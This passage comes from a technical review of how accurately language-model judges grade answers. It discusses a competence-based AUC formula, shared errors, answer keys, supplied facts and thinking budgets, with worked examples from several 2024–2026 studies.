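Most of the judges in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment graded worse on questions they had answered wrongly. Chen and colleagues turned this tendency into a formula that uses how often a judge can answer correctly to predict how well it can grade. They meant it for developers who improve an AI agent by repeatedly revising its written instructions, keeping a revision only if the agent then does better on test questions. This requires an answer key. Before a developer replaces the key with a judge, it helps to know whether the judge's scores separate correct answers from wrong ones at all.

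### A judge that solves the question privately

The model makes three assumptions:

1. The judge works out its own answer, which is correct with probability *c*, its competence. On any given question, this answer does not depend on the candidate's.
2. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to arrive at any of the *k* − 1 wrong answers, where *k* is the number of possible answers.
3. The judge passes a candidate answer that matches its own and fails any other.

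A correct candidate answer therefore passes whenever the judge is also correct. A wrong one passes only if the judge is wrong too and has arrived at the same wrong answer:

- share of correct answers passed = c
- share of wrong answers passed = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

Putting these two shares into the earlier AUC formula for a judge that only passes or fails answers gives:

AUC = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c) / (k − 1)) = ½ + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

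Suppose a judge can correctly answer 60% of a set of four-option questions. It passes 60% of correct answers and 0.4 / 3 = 13.3% of wrong ones. Its AUC is ½ + (0.6 × 4 − 1) / (2 × 3) = 0.733.

The formula gives an AUC of 0.5 when c = 1/k, the accuracy of random guessing. With four options, a judge must answer more than 25% of the questions correctly for its verdicts to be better than chance. Random noise in the judge's scores pulls AUC toward 0.5 but cannot move it past 0.5.

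With free-text answers, *k* is practically unlimited and the formula approaches (1 + c) / 2. The same judge with a competence of 0.6 would then have an AUC of 0.8. It grades better because two models that err independently almost never write the same wrong answer, so the judge hardly ever passes a wrong answer, though it still fails 40% of the correct ones.

### Mistakes that judge and candidate share

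Models often don't err independently. In the lease example, a judge and a candidate that both lack the low-value exemption may both calculate $8,028, even though the question has no fixed options. Chen and colleagues write ρ for the share of wrong candidate answers that match the judge's own answer, which gives a more general formula:

AUC = ½ × (1 + c − ρ)

When errors are independent, ρ equals (1 − c) / (k − 1). Shared errors raise ρ and lower AUC, so the original formula gives an upper bound. With shared errors, a competence above 1/k is still necessary for useful grading but does not guarantee it. For example, a judge with a competence of 0.4 on four-option questions is well above guessing, and the original formula gives it an AUC of 0.6. If half of the wrong candidate answers match its own, its AUC is only 0.45.

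There is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, which is close to the quantity used in the formula. The correlation was substantially higher among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. That correlation is between judges, though, while ρ depends on how the judge's errors match the candidate's.

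Older results on mathematics also suggest that shared errors matter. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, asked judges whether both, one or neither of two answers to a problem was correct. The four best judges recognized more than 95% of the pairs in which both answers were correct, but did worst when both were wrong. Two of the three problem sets had free-form answers, so the judges would rarely have accepted wrong answers if their errors were independent of the errors in those answers.

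When exactly one answer was correct, the judges did well if it came from the stronger model, but often chose correctly less than 20% of the time if it came from the weaker one. Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly, and they could predict 70% to 75% of verdicts from word choice or grammatical patterns. Shared errors could produce the same result, because when a strong model gets a problem wrong and a weak one gets it right, the judge may well make the same mistake as the strong model.

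### A judge that reads only the difficulty of the question

A judge can grade better than chance without reading the candidate answers. It only has to give high scores to answers to easy questions, since more of those answers are correct.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten score 1. One answer to the second question is correct, and all ten score 0. The AUC is 0.9 across all twenty answers. It is 0.5 within each question, because all ten answers have the same score.

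Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled figure into two parts:

pooled AUC = λ × AUC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUC between questions

λ is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer, in which both answers belong to the same question. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs do. The between-question AUC is 81/82, or 0.988, and 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.9. If an experiment has only one answer per question, λ is 0, and the pooled AUC cannot show whether the judge can tell a correct answer from a wrong one to the same question.

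Bulut reconstructed a published method that uses a model's internal activity after only four tokens of reasoning to predict whether the model will solve a problem. The method's AUC was 0.849 when pooled across problems but 0.496 within problems, which is indistinguishable from chance.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect in judges. When Claude Sonnet graded answers to factual questions, its pooled AUC was 0.855. Comparing only answers to the same question reduced it to 0.735. The correction affects their test of the formula because Sonnet's competence on these questions puts the upper bound at 0.783, which only the pooled AUC exceeds.

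They also derive how much the pooled figure can rise when the same questions are hard for both judge and candidate. If *p* is the candidate's accuracy on a question and p̄ is its average, the increase is:

½ × Cov(p, c) × (1 / p̄ − 1 / ((k − 1)(1 − p̄)))

The covariance, Cov(p, c), is large when the candidate and the judge succeed on the same questions. For free-text answers the second fraction disappears, so the inflation can be large.

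Within-question AUC requires several answers to each question and cannot use questions whose answers are all correct or all wrong. If every candidate gets a question wrong, the judge may well lack a fact about it too, so the measure can leave out some of the errors most relevant to a study of missing knowledge.

Stephan and colleagues explained 85% to 93% of the variation in a judge's grading accuracy by how well the judge and the two candidate models solved the problems themselves. But they fitted a separate regression for each judge across three sets of problems, so the judge's own score took only three values. Those values also depend on how hard each set was, so the regression cannot separate the effect of the judge's competence from that of difficulty.

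### How well the formula predicts grading

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on research mathematics questions with five options, factual questions with free-text answers, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, wrote the candidate answers. Sonnet graded all three sets, and Haiku also graded two of them. The judges' scores did not affect which revisions of the agent's instructions were kept, so grading did not change the answers being graded. They measured competence with a closed-book probe.

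| Questions | Judge | Competence | Upper bound | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 (within questions) |
| Factual | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 (within questions) |
| Factual | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 (within questions) |
| GPQA | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 (pooled) |
| GPQA | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 (pooled) |

Four of the five results are below the bound. The mathematics result fits the threshold well, since Sonnet's competence was barely above the guessing rate of 0.2 and its grading was no better than chance. On factual questions, Haiku was the more competent of the two judges but graded worse. It was grading its own answers, and by the formula its AUC of 0.634 implies a ρ of 0.365, almost equal to the fraction of questions it got wrong (0.367). This would happen if Haiku repeated nearly all its mistakes when it graded,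 although noise in its scores could also explain the result.

These within-question tests are approximate because the table gives the judge's competence as a plain average over questions. The within-question version of the bound requires an average over only the questions with both correct and wrong answers, weighted by the number of pairs.

The exception is Haiku on GPQA, where the AUC of 0.794 exceeds the bound of 0.694. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that GPQA had only one answer per question, so difficulty may have inflated the pooled AUC. But in their own formula, with 141 correct answers out of 198 and four options, the fraction terms come to about 0.25 and the covariance cannot exceed 0.16, so the increase is at most 0.02. The increase could be larger only if Haiku's scores directly reflected difficulty, as in the two-question example.

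The other explanation is that Haiku was more competent when grading than when answering alone. Chen and colleagues write that a competence of 0.66 would be enough, but their formula gives a bound of only 0.773 at that value. The competence needed is 0.691. That is conceivable, since 71% of Haiku's candidate answers were correct, though it wrote those with the help of an instruction document.

The team then repeated the experiment with four judges from other developers. For each judge, the table compares the observed AUC with the formula's value at that judge's measured competence.

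| Judge | Mathematics: formula | Observed | Factual: formula | Observed | GPQA: formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| MiMo-7B | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

All four judges graded factual answers much better than mathematics, as Sonnet had. But four of the twelve results exceed the formula's value. The team had not kept these judges' individual scores and could report only pooled AUC, so the replication repeats the general pattern but does not test the bound. DeepSeek-8B and MiMo-7B also show that a judge can clear the threshold and still grade no better than chance. They answered 37% and 42% of the GPQA questions correctly, well above the guessing rate of 25%.

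A much larger experiment supports the direction of the effect but not the size. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered each of 15,336 questions many times and then ranked its own answers in small pools. Because the same model answered and ranked, the share of its answers that were correct is a rough measure of the judge's competence on each question. Where that share was lowest, the judge's AUC within a pool was below 0.5, which is worse than chance. The AUC rose steeply as the share increased, and was halfway from chance to its ceiling when only 14.7% of the answers were correct. The result was similar when every pool contained two correct and six wrong answers.

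The formula can produce such an early rise only if the ceiling is below 0.65, because at a competence of 0.147 it gives at most 0.574 for any number of options. A ceiling that low is unlikely, since the same judge averaged 0.849 on answers from another model. The judge could probably recognize correct answers that it seldom produced, partly because it could compare several worked solutions. The prompts may also have lowered the share of correct answers, since they included an instruction to consider a different option each time.

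Chen and colleagues also ran a small trial in which judges decided which revisions of an agent's instructions to keep. On factual questions, a judge with a within-question AUC of 0.735 never accepted a revision that made the agent worse, while a judge with an AUC of 0.620 had a false acceptance rate of 0.33. But the better judge had a false rejection rate of 0.44, and its agent's final score was 0.825, compared with 0.875 when revisions were kept or rejected at random. Each condition had three runs, and the ranges for those two scores overlap.

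### Ways to mismeasure competence

The formula is only as good as the estimate of *c*, and small choices in measuring it change the result.

The bound depends partly on whether unfinished attempts are counted as wrong or left out. A model that reasons at length may reach its token limit before it answers. Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA was 0.840 with unfinished attempts left out and 0.626 with them counted as wrong, which means that about a quarter of its attempts ran out of tokens. Models tend to run out on the questions that are hardest for them, so leaving those attempts out makes a judge look more competent than it is. Leaving them out would raise Sonnet's bound from 0.751 to 0.893.

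A judge may also have seen a public test, with its answers, during training. To estimate this effect, Chen and colleagues gave Sonnet hard physics, chemistry and biology questions from SuperGPQA, a newer and larger collection. Its accuracy fell from 0.626 on GPQA to 0.547. Some of that drop may reflect differences between the two sets of questions. But if 0.547 is the right estimate of Sonnet's accuracy without prior exposure, the bound on GPQA falls to 0.698, and Sonnet's observed 0.735 is a second violation of the bound.

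The team also ran the formula in reverse to estimate competence from grading alone:

c = ((k − 1)(2 × AUC − 1) + 1) / k

This gave 0.602 for Sonnet, close to the other two estimates. For Haiku it gave 0.691, while the SuperGPQA questions gave 0.353. Both reverse estimates rely on pooled AUC and assume the formula is true, so they can't test it.

An experimenter can also accidentally hide a judge's ability to grade. In an early version of their experiment, Chen and colleagues showed the judge the letter of the chosen option but not its text. The judge had nothing to compare with its own solution, so its AUC made it look unable to grade at all.

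The most serious problem is that the formula requires the judge's competence while grading, but the experimenter measures that competence while the judge answers alone. Chen and colleagues expect it to be higher during grading, at least where the task is mostly recall, because a candidate answer can help the judge remember or give it steps to check. They therefore treat the closed-book figure as a lower limit.

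A judge's ability to answer can also be too high an estimate of its ability to grade. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on pairs of answers to mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Judges preferred the wrong answer between 14% and 37% of the time, depending on the judge, on problems they had solved alone. In one problem, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the point that must lie on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 10 on its own. As a judge, it praised a solution that arrived at 4 and rejected the one that arrived at 10.

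Some of these failures may come from chance, since a model that solves a problem in only half its attempts will sometimes solve it alone and then fail while judging. But Sun and colleagues reduced the failures by training Qwen to solve each problem before judging and rewarding it for both the solution and the verdict. Its error rate on problems it could solve fell from 37.3% to 21.1%, compared with 30.4% when they rewarded only the verdict.

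### When checking is easier than solving

The model does not cover answers that a judge can check without solving the question. Someone who cannot find the factors of 8,051 can still confirm them by multiplying 83 by 97. In the lease example, a judge that knows nothing about IFRS 16 can reject an expense of $25,000 for 2023, because Abigail pays only $21,000 over the whole lease. The model also does not cover grading with a rubric (a list of criteria) or outside evidence. In these cases, the formula can underestimate how well the judge grades.

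*Hard2Verify* (2025) found this advantage in difficult mathematics. Three models wrote solutions and then checked their own work step by step, and each graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The advantage is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that approved every step would grade as many correctly as it had written correctly. All three did better than that, so they must have caught some of their own mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) argues that researchers should therefore study verification as a separate ability instead of assuming that it follows from the ability to solve problems.

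Checking one step is also different from grading a final answer. A judge that doesn't know which accounting rule applies can still find an arithmetic error, but it may not notice when a solution with correct arithmetic uses the wrong rule.

### Competence combines knowledge and reasoning

Even where the formula works, it predicts how often a judge errs but not why. Suppose two judges each correctly answer 60% of a set of free-text accounting questions. One gets the rest wrong because it doesn't know the rules, and the other because it overlooks dates and amounts. Both have a competence of 0.6, so the formula gives both an AUC of 0.8, although they need different remedies.

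Shared errors might help distinguish missing knowledge from careless reasoning. Two models that lack the same rule seem more likely to reach the same wrong answer than two models that make unrelated slips. If so, missing knowledge would lead to more false acceptances, and careless reasoning to more false rejections. Chen and colleagues did not test this, and models can also share habits of careless reasoning.

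A model's measured ability to answer depends partly on its token limit. Sonnet ran out of tokens on a quarter of its GPQA attempts, and each of these counted against its competence, whether it lacked a fact or was a few steps from the answer. Bulut tested two small models on mathematics problems at progressively higher token limits, after setting aside the problems that each model solved almost immediately. Ministral-3 3B solved none of its remaining problems with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192, while Gemma-4 E4B solved 10% to 12% at every limit. At the lowest limit, both would have looked similarly incompetent, although only Ministral was held back by a lack of tokens.

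## What changes when the judge is given the facts?

An experimenter can't tell from a competence score why a judge errs. To find out, they can give the judge the relevant facts, keep the thinking budget the same, and ask it to grade the same answers again. Its grading should improve if it erred because it didn't know the rules, but not if it erred because it overlooked dates.

This works only if the supplied text adds facts without also doing some of the judge's thinking, which an answer key often does.

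### From a general rule to the finished answer

An experimenter could give a judge any of the following before it grades an answer about Abigail's telephones. The rows are ordered roughly by how much each kind of help leaves the judge to work out, from most to least.

| What the judge receives | In the lease example | What the judge still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| General rules | The two exemptions in IFRS 16, and how to account for an exempt lease | See that telephones qualify, spread the rentals, count nine months, subtract the payment |
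| Specific premises | Telephones are low-value assets, Abigail uses the exemption, and she spreads the rentals evenly | Spread the rentals, count nine months, subtract the payment |
| Retrieved passages | Several pages from the standard and an accounting manual | Find the relevant lines, if they are there, and apply them |
| Worked solution | The three-line calculation in the key | Follow the steps and compare |
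| Final answer | $7,875, of which $4,875 is accrued | Compare the figures |

Retrieved passages are hard to place in this order because a search may return the general rule, a worked example about telephones, or nothing useful. The judge has to read all the results to find out which.

The answer key in the last row contains no accounting rules. A judge that doesn't know the low-value exemption will pass an answer of $7,875 because it matches the key. A judge that knows the exemption but overlooks the April start will fail an answer of $10,500 because it doesn't match. The key corrects both verdicts, so the correction doesn't show which judge lacked a fact.

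Giving the two judges the premises without the conclusion distinguishes them better. With the premises in the second row, the judge that lacked the exemption can work out $7,875, while the judge that overlooks the April start will still expect $10,500. The separation isn't perfect, because deciding which facts matter is part of the thinking, and whoever writes the premises has already done it. The experimenter could supply both exemptions and let the judge choose, but a judge that chooses the wrong one will look as though missing facts weren't the problem.

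### A key replaces solving with comparing

*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that models given a reference graded answers accurately, even on questions they had answered wrongly themselves. GPT-4o did the same with a human-written key in the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues. Neither result shows how much the facts helped and how much it helped to have an answer to compare with.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested facts and answer keys on the same items. In HaluEval, the dataset they used, each question comes with a correct answer, an invented one and a short text containing the relevant knowledge. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded 500 such pairs. Balanced accuracy averages the share of wrong answers the judge caught and the share of correct answers it passed. For a pass-or-fail judge, this equals the AUC.

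| What the judge saw | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 20% | 78% | 0.79 |
| Question and answer | 54% | 83% | 0.645 |
| Question, answer and supporting text | 15% | 85% | 0.852 |
| Question, answer and reference answer | 4% | 88% | 0.919 |

(The shares of wrong answers caught in the first two rows follow from the other two columns.)

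The supporting text, which is close to the premises in the lease example, helped the judge a lot, but the reference answer helped more. Adding the reference when the judge already had the supporting text raised its balanced accuracy by a further 0.051. The judge therefore still made some errors after receiving the facts, either because the text did not settle the question or because the judge did not use it well. Kumar and colleagues point out that part of the reference's advantage is mechanical, since a correct answer in this collection repeats the reference.

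The first row complicates the comparison because the judge did better without the question than with it. The supporting text therefore seems to raise the score by 0.21 if the baseline includes the question, but by only 0.06 if it doesn't. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question prompts the judge to form its own belief about the answer and then use that belief as an answer key, as judges do in Chen and colleagues' model of private solving. But the prompts also differed in wording, and the judge may have scored 0.79 without the question by recognizing the style of invented answers.

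An answer key can also make grading worse. Kumar and colleagues asked the same judge to find factual errors in news summaries, a task where many different summaries are acceptable. When the judge had only the article, its balanced accuracy was 0.769, and it wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences. When it also had a good human-written summary, its balanced accuracy fell to 0.618 and it flagged 70% of correct sentences, apparently because it treated anything missing from that summary as unsupported. The experiment tested one judge on one collection, though two repeat runs gave nearly the same result.

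### Solar cells with computed answers

Most of these experiments rely on human-written labels, which can be wrong. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, avoided this problem by computing the correct answers. They used templates to write 755 questions that a database query could answer from 45,441 records of experimental solar cells made with perovskites, a family of crystalline materials. Some questions ask for one number from one paper. Others ask for the highest value, a count of papers, a median, a list of papers that meet a condition, a comparison between two materials or a trend over several years.

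Six systems, all using the model Qwen3-14B, answered every question, for a total of 4,530 answers. One system answered from memory, four searched the text of papers in different ways, and one combined text search with database queries. An answer counted as correct if it was within 1% of the computed value for a question about a single paper, within 5% for a median, or exactly right for a count. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct.

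Three judges then graded all the answers under three conditions:

- with the computed key and the rule for how close an answer must be
- with retrieved material, meaning up to eight passages (about 2,400 words) and, for the database system, its queries and their results
- with only the question and the answer

Claude Opus 5.5 was a leading model at the time. The other two judges, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The last column of the table is calculated from the two error rates.

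| Judge | Condition | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Neither | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.65 |
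| Qwen3-14B | Neither | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | Key | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | Neither | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.60 |

The key made a great difference to every judge. With it, Opus also ranked the six systems in the right order. Without any help, both Qwen judges gave first place to the system that answered from memory, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. Qwen3-14B had written the answers itself, so it probably made many of the same mistakes when grading them.

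The rise in kappa from 0.557 to 0.982 can't be attributed to facts alone, because the key also gave Opus the finished result of a calculation across many records and the rule for how close an answer must be. The other conditions apparently lacked that rule. The papers also contain ambiguities that only a rule can settle, such as whether a "highest efficiency" question includes cells built from several stacked layers. Some correct answers may therefore have been rejected because of a difference in standards. A fourth condition, with the rules but no key, would have shown how many.

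Chance variation between runs is a smaller concern, because Opus gave the same verdict at least 97% of the time in every condition when it regraded 300 randomly chosen answers. But it graded 10 answers at a time with the retrieved material and 25 at a time with the key or with nothing extra, so it may have thought longer about each answer when it had the retrieved material. The questions, answers and verdicts aren't public, so other researchers can't sort the errors by cause.

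### Generous judges and strict ones

Without an answer key, the Qwen judges accepted about half of all wrong answers. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) also found, across three languages, that judges tended to give wrong answers too much credit without a reference answer. They first tested what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and a comparison with a sample of human labels showed that the changes were generally improvements.

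The 85% figure is the most extreme result. It also counts every reversal, whether the reference supplied a fact the judge lacked or something it could have worked out itself. The test of the judge's knowledge could help separate these cases. If reversals were just as common on questions the judge could answer, the reference must often be doing something other than filling gaps in its knowledge.

A judge without an answer key can also be too strict. Opus without a key rejected 30.7% of correct answers about solar cells and accepted only 11.1% of wrong ones. A judge that can't verify an answer has to lean toward accepting or rejecting it, and which way it leans may depend on the model and on how convincing the answers look. The overall score a judge reports can therefore be accurate by accident. With the retrieved material, Opus put the systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true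 20.4%, because the correct answers it rejected roughly balanced the wrong ones it accepted.

### Eight passages cannot contain a median

With the retrieved material, Opus's kappa rose only from 0.557 to 0.576, and its balanced accuracy did not change. This small gain does not rule out missing facts as the cause of its errors.

But the passages did not contain most of the missing facts. Suppose a question asks for the median efficiency of a type of cell that appears in 300 papers. Even if each of the eight passages reports a relevant value, the judge has only eight of the 300 values and cannot work out the right median from them, however long it thinks. On comparisons between materials and trends over time, Opus's kappa was at most 0.09 without the key, and 0.90 and 0.92 with it. The passage condition therefore tested whether having a small part of the facts helps, and for questions like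 these it did not.

Questions about a single paper make a better test, since one passage can contain the answer. Even with the retrieved passages, Opus still accepted 30.0% of wrong answers to these questions, down from 35.0%. Han and colleagues explain that a paper usually reports many cells, including untreated ones made for comparison. If a candidate answer gives an efficiency of 16.5% and a passage mentions a cell with that efficiency, the judge can't tell from the passage whether it was the paper's best cell. The search may also have missed the right page. The passages seem to be the ones the candidate systems had retrieved, in which case a missing page could have misled both the candidate and its judge.

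The smaller judges gained more from the same material. Qwen3-14B accepted far fewer wrong answers and rejected hardly any more correct ones, so its judgment improved. Qwen3-8B mainly became stricter. Its agreement with the computed labels rose from 49.2% to 70.5%, but strictness raises agreement when most answers are wrong. The share of correct answers it rejected doubled, and its balanced accuracy rose only from 0.60 to 0.65.

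### Answers drawn from a database

The database system is the clearest case, because its queries show exactly how it reached an answer. It was the best of the six systems, with 52.6% of its answers correct and about 358 wrong. Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers (about 167) when it saw only the question and the answer, 26.0% (about 93) when it also saw the retrieved material with the queries and their results, and 0.8% (about 3) when it had the answer key.

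The queries helped because a judge can find errors in them. Opus noticed that some calculated a mean where the question asked for a median. Others used a loose text search that mixed cells containing only tin with cells containing tin and lead. A reader could not have found either mistake from the final sentence alone.

Part of the fall from 46.6% to 26.0% came from greater strictness. Han and colleagues report the accuracy that Opus assigned to this system in each condition, and those figures imply that the share of correct answers Opus rejected rose from about 16% to 24%. Giving Opus the queries and passages removed about 74 false acceptances but added about 33 false rejections. The added rejections may have occurred because a flawed query can still produce a correct answer. For example, if a loose filter lets in a few extra cells but moves the median by less than 5%, the answer counts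 as correct, but a judge that spots the flaw has good grounds to reject it.

The remaining 26.0% is harder to interpret. It shows that seeing the work was often not enough, but it can't show why. Opus may have:

- overlooked a fault that was visible in the query, which more thinking might have caught
- not known how the database records a certain material, so that a faulty filter looked sound
- needed records that the query had left out, since a wrong query does not return the right data
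- applied a different standard, for example about which cells count

The key brought the rate down to 0.8%, but it would have corrected all four kinds of error, so the drop does not show how common each was. A better test would give Opus the correct query without its result. Opus would then have the right definitions and filters, but would have to compare the two queries and notice what the candidate did wrong. If Opus still accepted the wrong answer, the experimenter could rule out ignorance of the definitions and try a larger thinking budget.

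### Errors that remain with the key

Qwen3-14B had the answer key and the rule for applying it, yet its kappa was only 0.673. It gave about 525 wrong verdicts out of 4,530, compared with about 2,030 when it had neither. Opus graded the same answers almost perfectly with the same keys, so the keys contained what a judge needed, and missing knowledge can't explain most of the 525 errors.

A judge given the answer key might still err from too little deliberation. It has to find the relevant number in a few sentences of text and decide whether it is close enough to the key. For example, 18.3% is not within 1% of 18.5%, because the margin is only 0.185 percentage points. Some experiments separately test whether more time would correct such slips. They remove the key while varying the effort level.

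A judge may also disregard the reference answer it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers in four sets of factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference they were shown. A judge that followed the instruction would pass any candidate answer that matched the replacement. In one version, the replacement was a random answer of the same type, such as a different person's name. In another, it was a plausible wrong answer.

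On a set of science questions, the random replacements reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what a judge would score by failing every answer. Plausible replacements reduced it from 99.1% to 77.1%. The most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the reference. GPT-5 lost only about two points with random replacements, so newer models may be much less prone to this problem. When Lee and colleagues chose a wrong reference that agreed with the judge's mistaken belief, the loss almost disappeared. The judges could evidently follow a reference, but often did not when it contradicted what they believed.

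This affects how to interpret cases where giving the judge a fact doesn't change its verdict. Suppose a judge believes that IFRS 16 exempts only leases of up to twelve months. An experimenter gives it the text that also exempts leases of low-value assets, and it still marks the answer of $7,875 wrong. The experimenter might conclude that the error had nothing to do with knowledge, when the judge held a false belief too firmly for one sentence to change it. Lee and colleagues found that the problem was worst for stable, well-known facts and mild for facts that change quickly, about which a judge presumably has weaker beliefs.

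### Irrelevant text, wrong keys and missing facts

A judge given extra text may change its verdicts for reasons unrelated to the text's content. It may find fault more readily, or treat the presence of a document as a sign that something is wrong. Experimenters can check for this by giving the judge irrelevant text of the same length and measuring how much its verdicts change.

Kumar and colleagues tested an AI judge on answers from systems that work from retrieved passages. People had marked the errors in each answer, and the judge had to find them with no source, with the true source, or with another answer's source of similar length.

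| Source | Share of marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 12.4 |
| Another answer's source | 0.761 | 20.9 |
| True source | 0.923 | 7.5 |

Irrelevant text produced about half of the gain in errors found, so an experimenter without this control would have wrongly credited the whole gain to the facts. The two sources had different effects on false complaints, as the irrelevant source made the judge complain about nearly everything, while the true source made it more selective. The first column is less certain than the second because a language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error, and a stricter matching method, used on similar answers, found no gain from the true source. The solar-cell experiment had no irrelevant-text control, so Qwen3-8B may have become stricter just because it was given passages, regardless of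 what they said.

For a key, the equivalent control is a wrong key. If a judge is really comparing answers with the key, a wrong one should change its verdicts in a predictable direction. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) defines a measure for this in a setting where judges label recordings. The reference-follow rate is the share of wrongly labeled recordings for which the judge repeats the wrong label:

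RF = Pr(judge's label = supplied label | supplied label is wrong)

A rate of 0 means the judge never repeats a wrong label, and 1 means it always does. The audit's design also places the same wrong label before the question, after it, in the system instructions and in a grading hint. If the rate varies widely between these positions, where the label appears affects the judge as well as what it says.

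Krumdick and colleagues' judges followed wrong keys and became much less accurate as a result, while Lee and colleagues' judges often ignored them. The plausibility of the keys may explain the difference. Krumdick and colleagues used edited versions of real answers, which were presumably plausible, and Lee and colleagues also found that judges follow plausible replacements more often than random ones. An experimenter who wants to know whether a judge reads the key should therefore use a believable wrong key, because an absurd one mainly tests whether the judge will obey an instruction it has reason to doubt.

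The last control is to check that the supplied text contains the needed fact. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) includes such a check in its grading method, FactForm. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone, so the candidate answer can't influence the results. A second step condenses the results into a short note, or writes "none" if they don't settle the question. An experimenter could use this step to sort the items, then measure the effect of facts only on items that received a note. The items marked "none" could be used to measure the effect of extra text that lacks the fact, although they are probably harder questions too.

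Feng and colleagues also found cases in which facts help a judge more than an answer key does. Among the answers they used to develop the method, 26 were factually correct but missing from the key. Judges given only the key scored these answers between 0.291 and 0.339 on average, where 1 means correct. Judges given retrieved facts scored them between 0.645 and 0.780.

Experimenters can also remove the needed fact from a text and keep the rest. Kumar and colleagues picked out the three source sentences closest to each claim in an answer, about 11% of the source. The judge found 98% as many errors with these sentences alone as with the whole source. It made almost three times as many false complaints when given everything except these sentences. Both versions come from the same document, so subject and style can't explain the difference, but length might, because the second version was about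 eight times as long.

For some questions, an experimenter can't supply the missing fact without giving away the answer, even with a perfect check on the supplied text. If the question is who wrote a certain novel, the missing fact is the answer, and a judge given that fact has almost nothing left to work out. An experimenter can supply premises without the conclusion only when a question takes several steps to answer, as the one about Abigail's lease does.

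## What changes when the judge is given more room to think?

Instead of supplying more facts, an experiment can let the judge think more while keeping the question, the candidate answer and the supplied facts the same. A judge that overlooked the April start should now reject the answer of $10,500, while one that never learned the low-value exemption should keep rejecting $7,875.

### Five ways to vary the thinking budget

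Experimenters can give a judge more room to think in several ways, and each changes something else too.

| Method | What the experimenter changes | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on or off | Whether the judge reasons at length before its verdict | Developers train the two modes differently and may recommend different sampling settings |
| Effort level | A setting such as low, medium or high | The model decides how much longer to think, if at all |
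| Token limit | The most tokens the judge may write | A low limit cuts off some attempts before the verdict |
| Several samples and a vote | The number of separate verdicts | No single attempt gets any longer |
| Step-by-step checking | Whether the judge checks each step of an answer separately | The judge sees less of the answer at a time and has more chances to find fault |

Raising a judge's token limit can increase its measured accuracy without improving its judgment. If the experimenter counts unfinished attempts as wrong, as Chen and colleagues did when they measured competence, a higher limit will raise accuracy just because more attempts finish. The experimenter can avoid this by counting unfinished attempts separately, or by stopping the judge at the limit and asking for its verdict.

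A vote can even do harm. If each run gives the right verdict with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The vote raises a *p* of 0.7 to 0.78 but lowers a *p* of 0.4 to 0.35. A judge that overlooks the April start in most of its runs will therefore do worse with a vote than without one.

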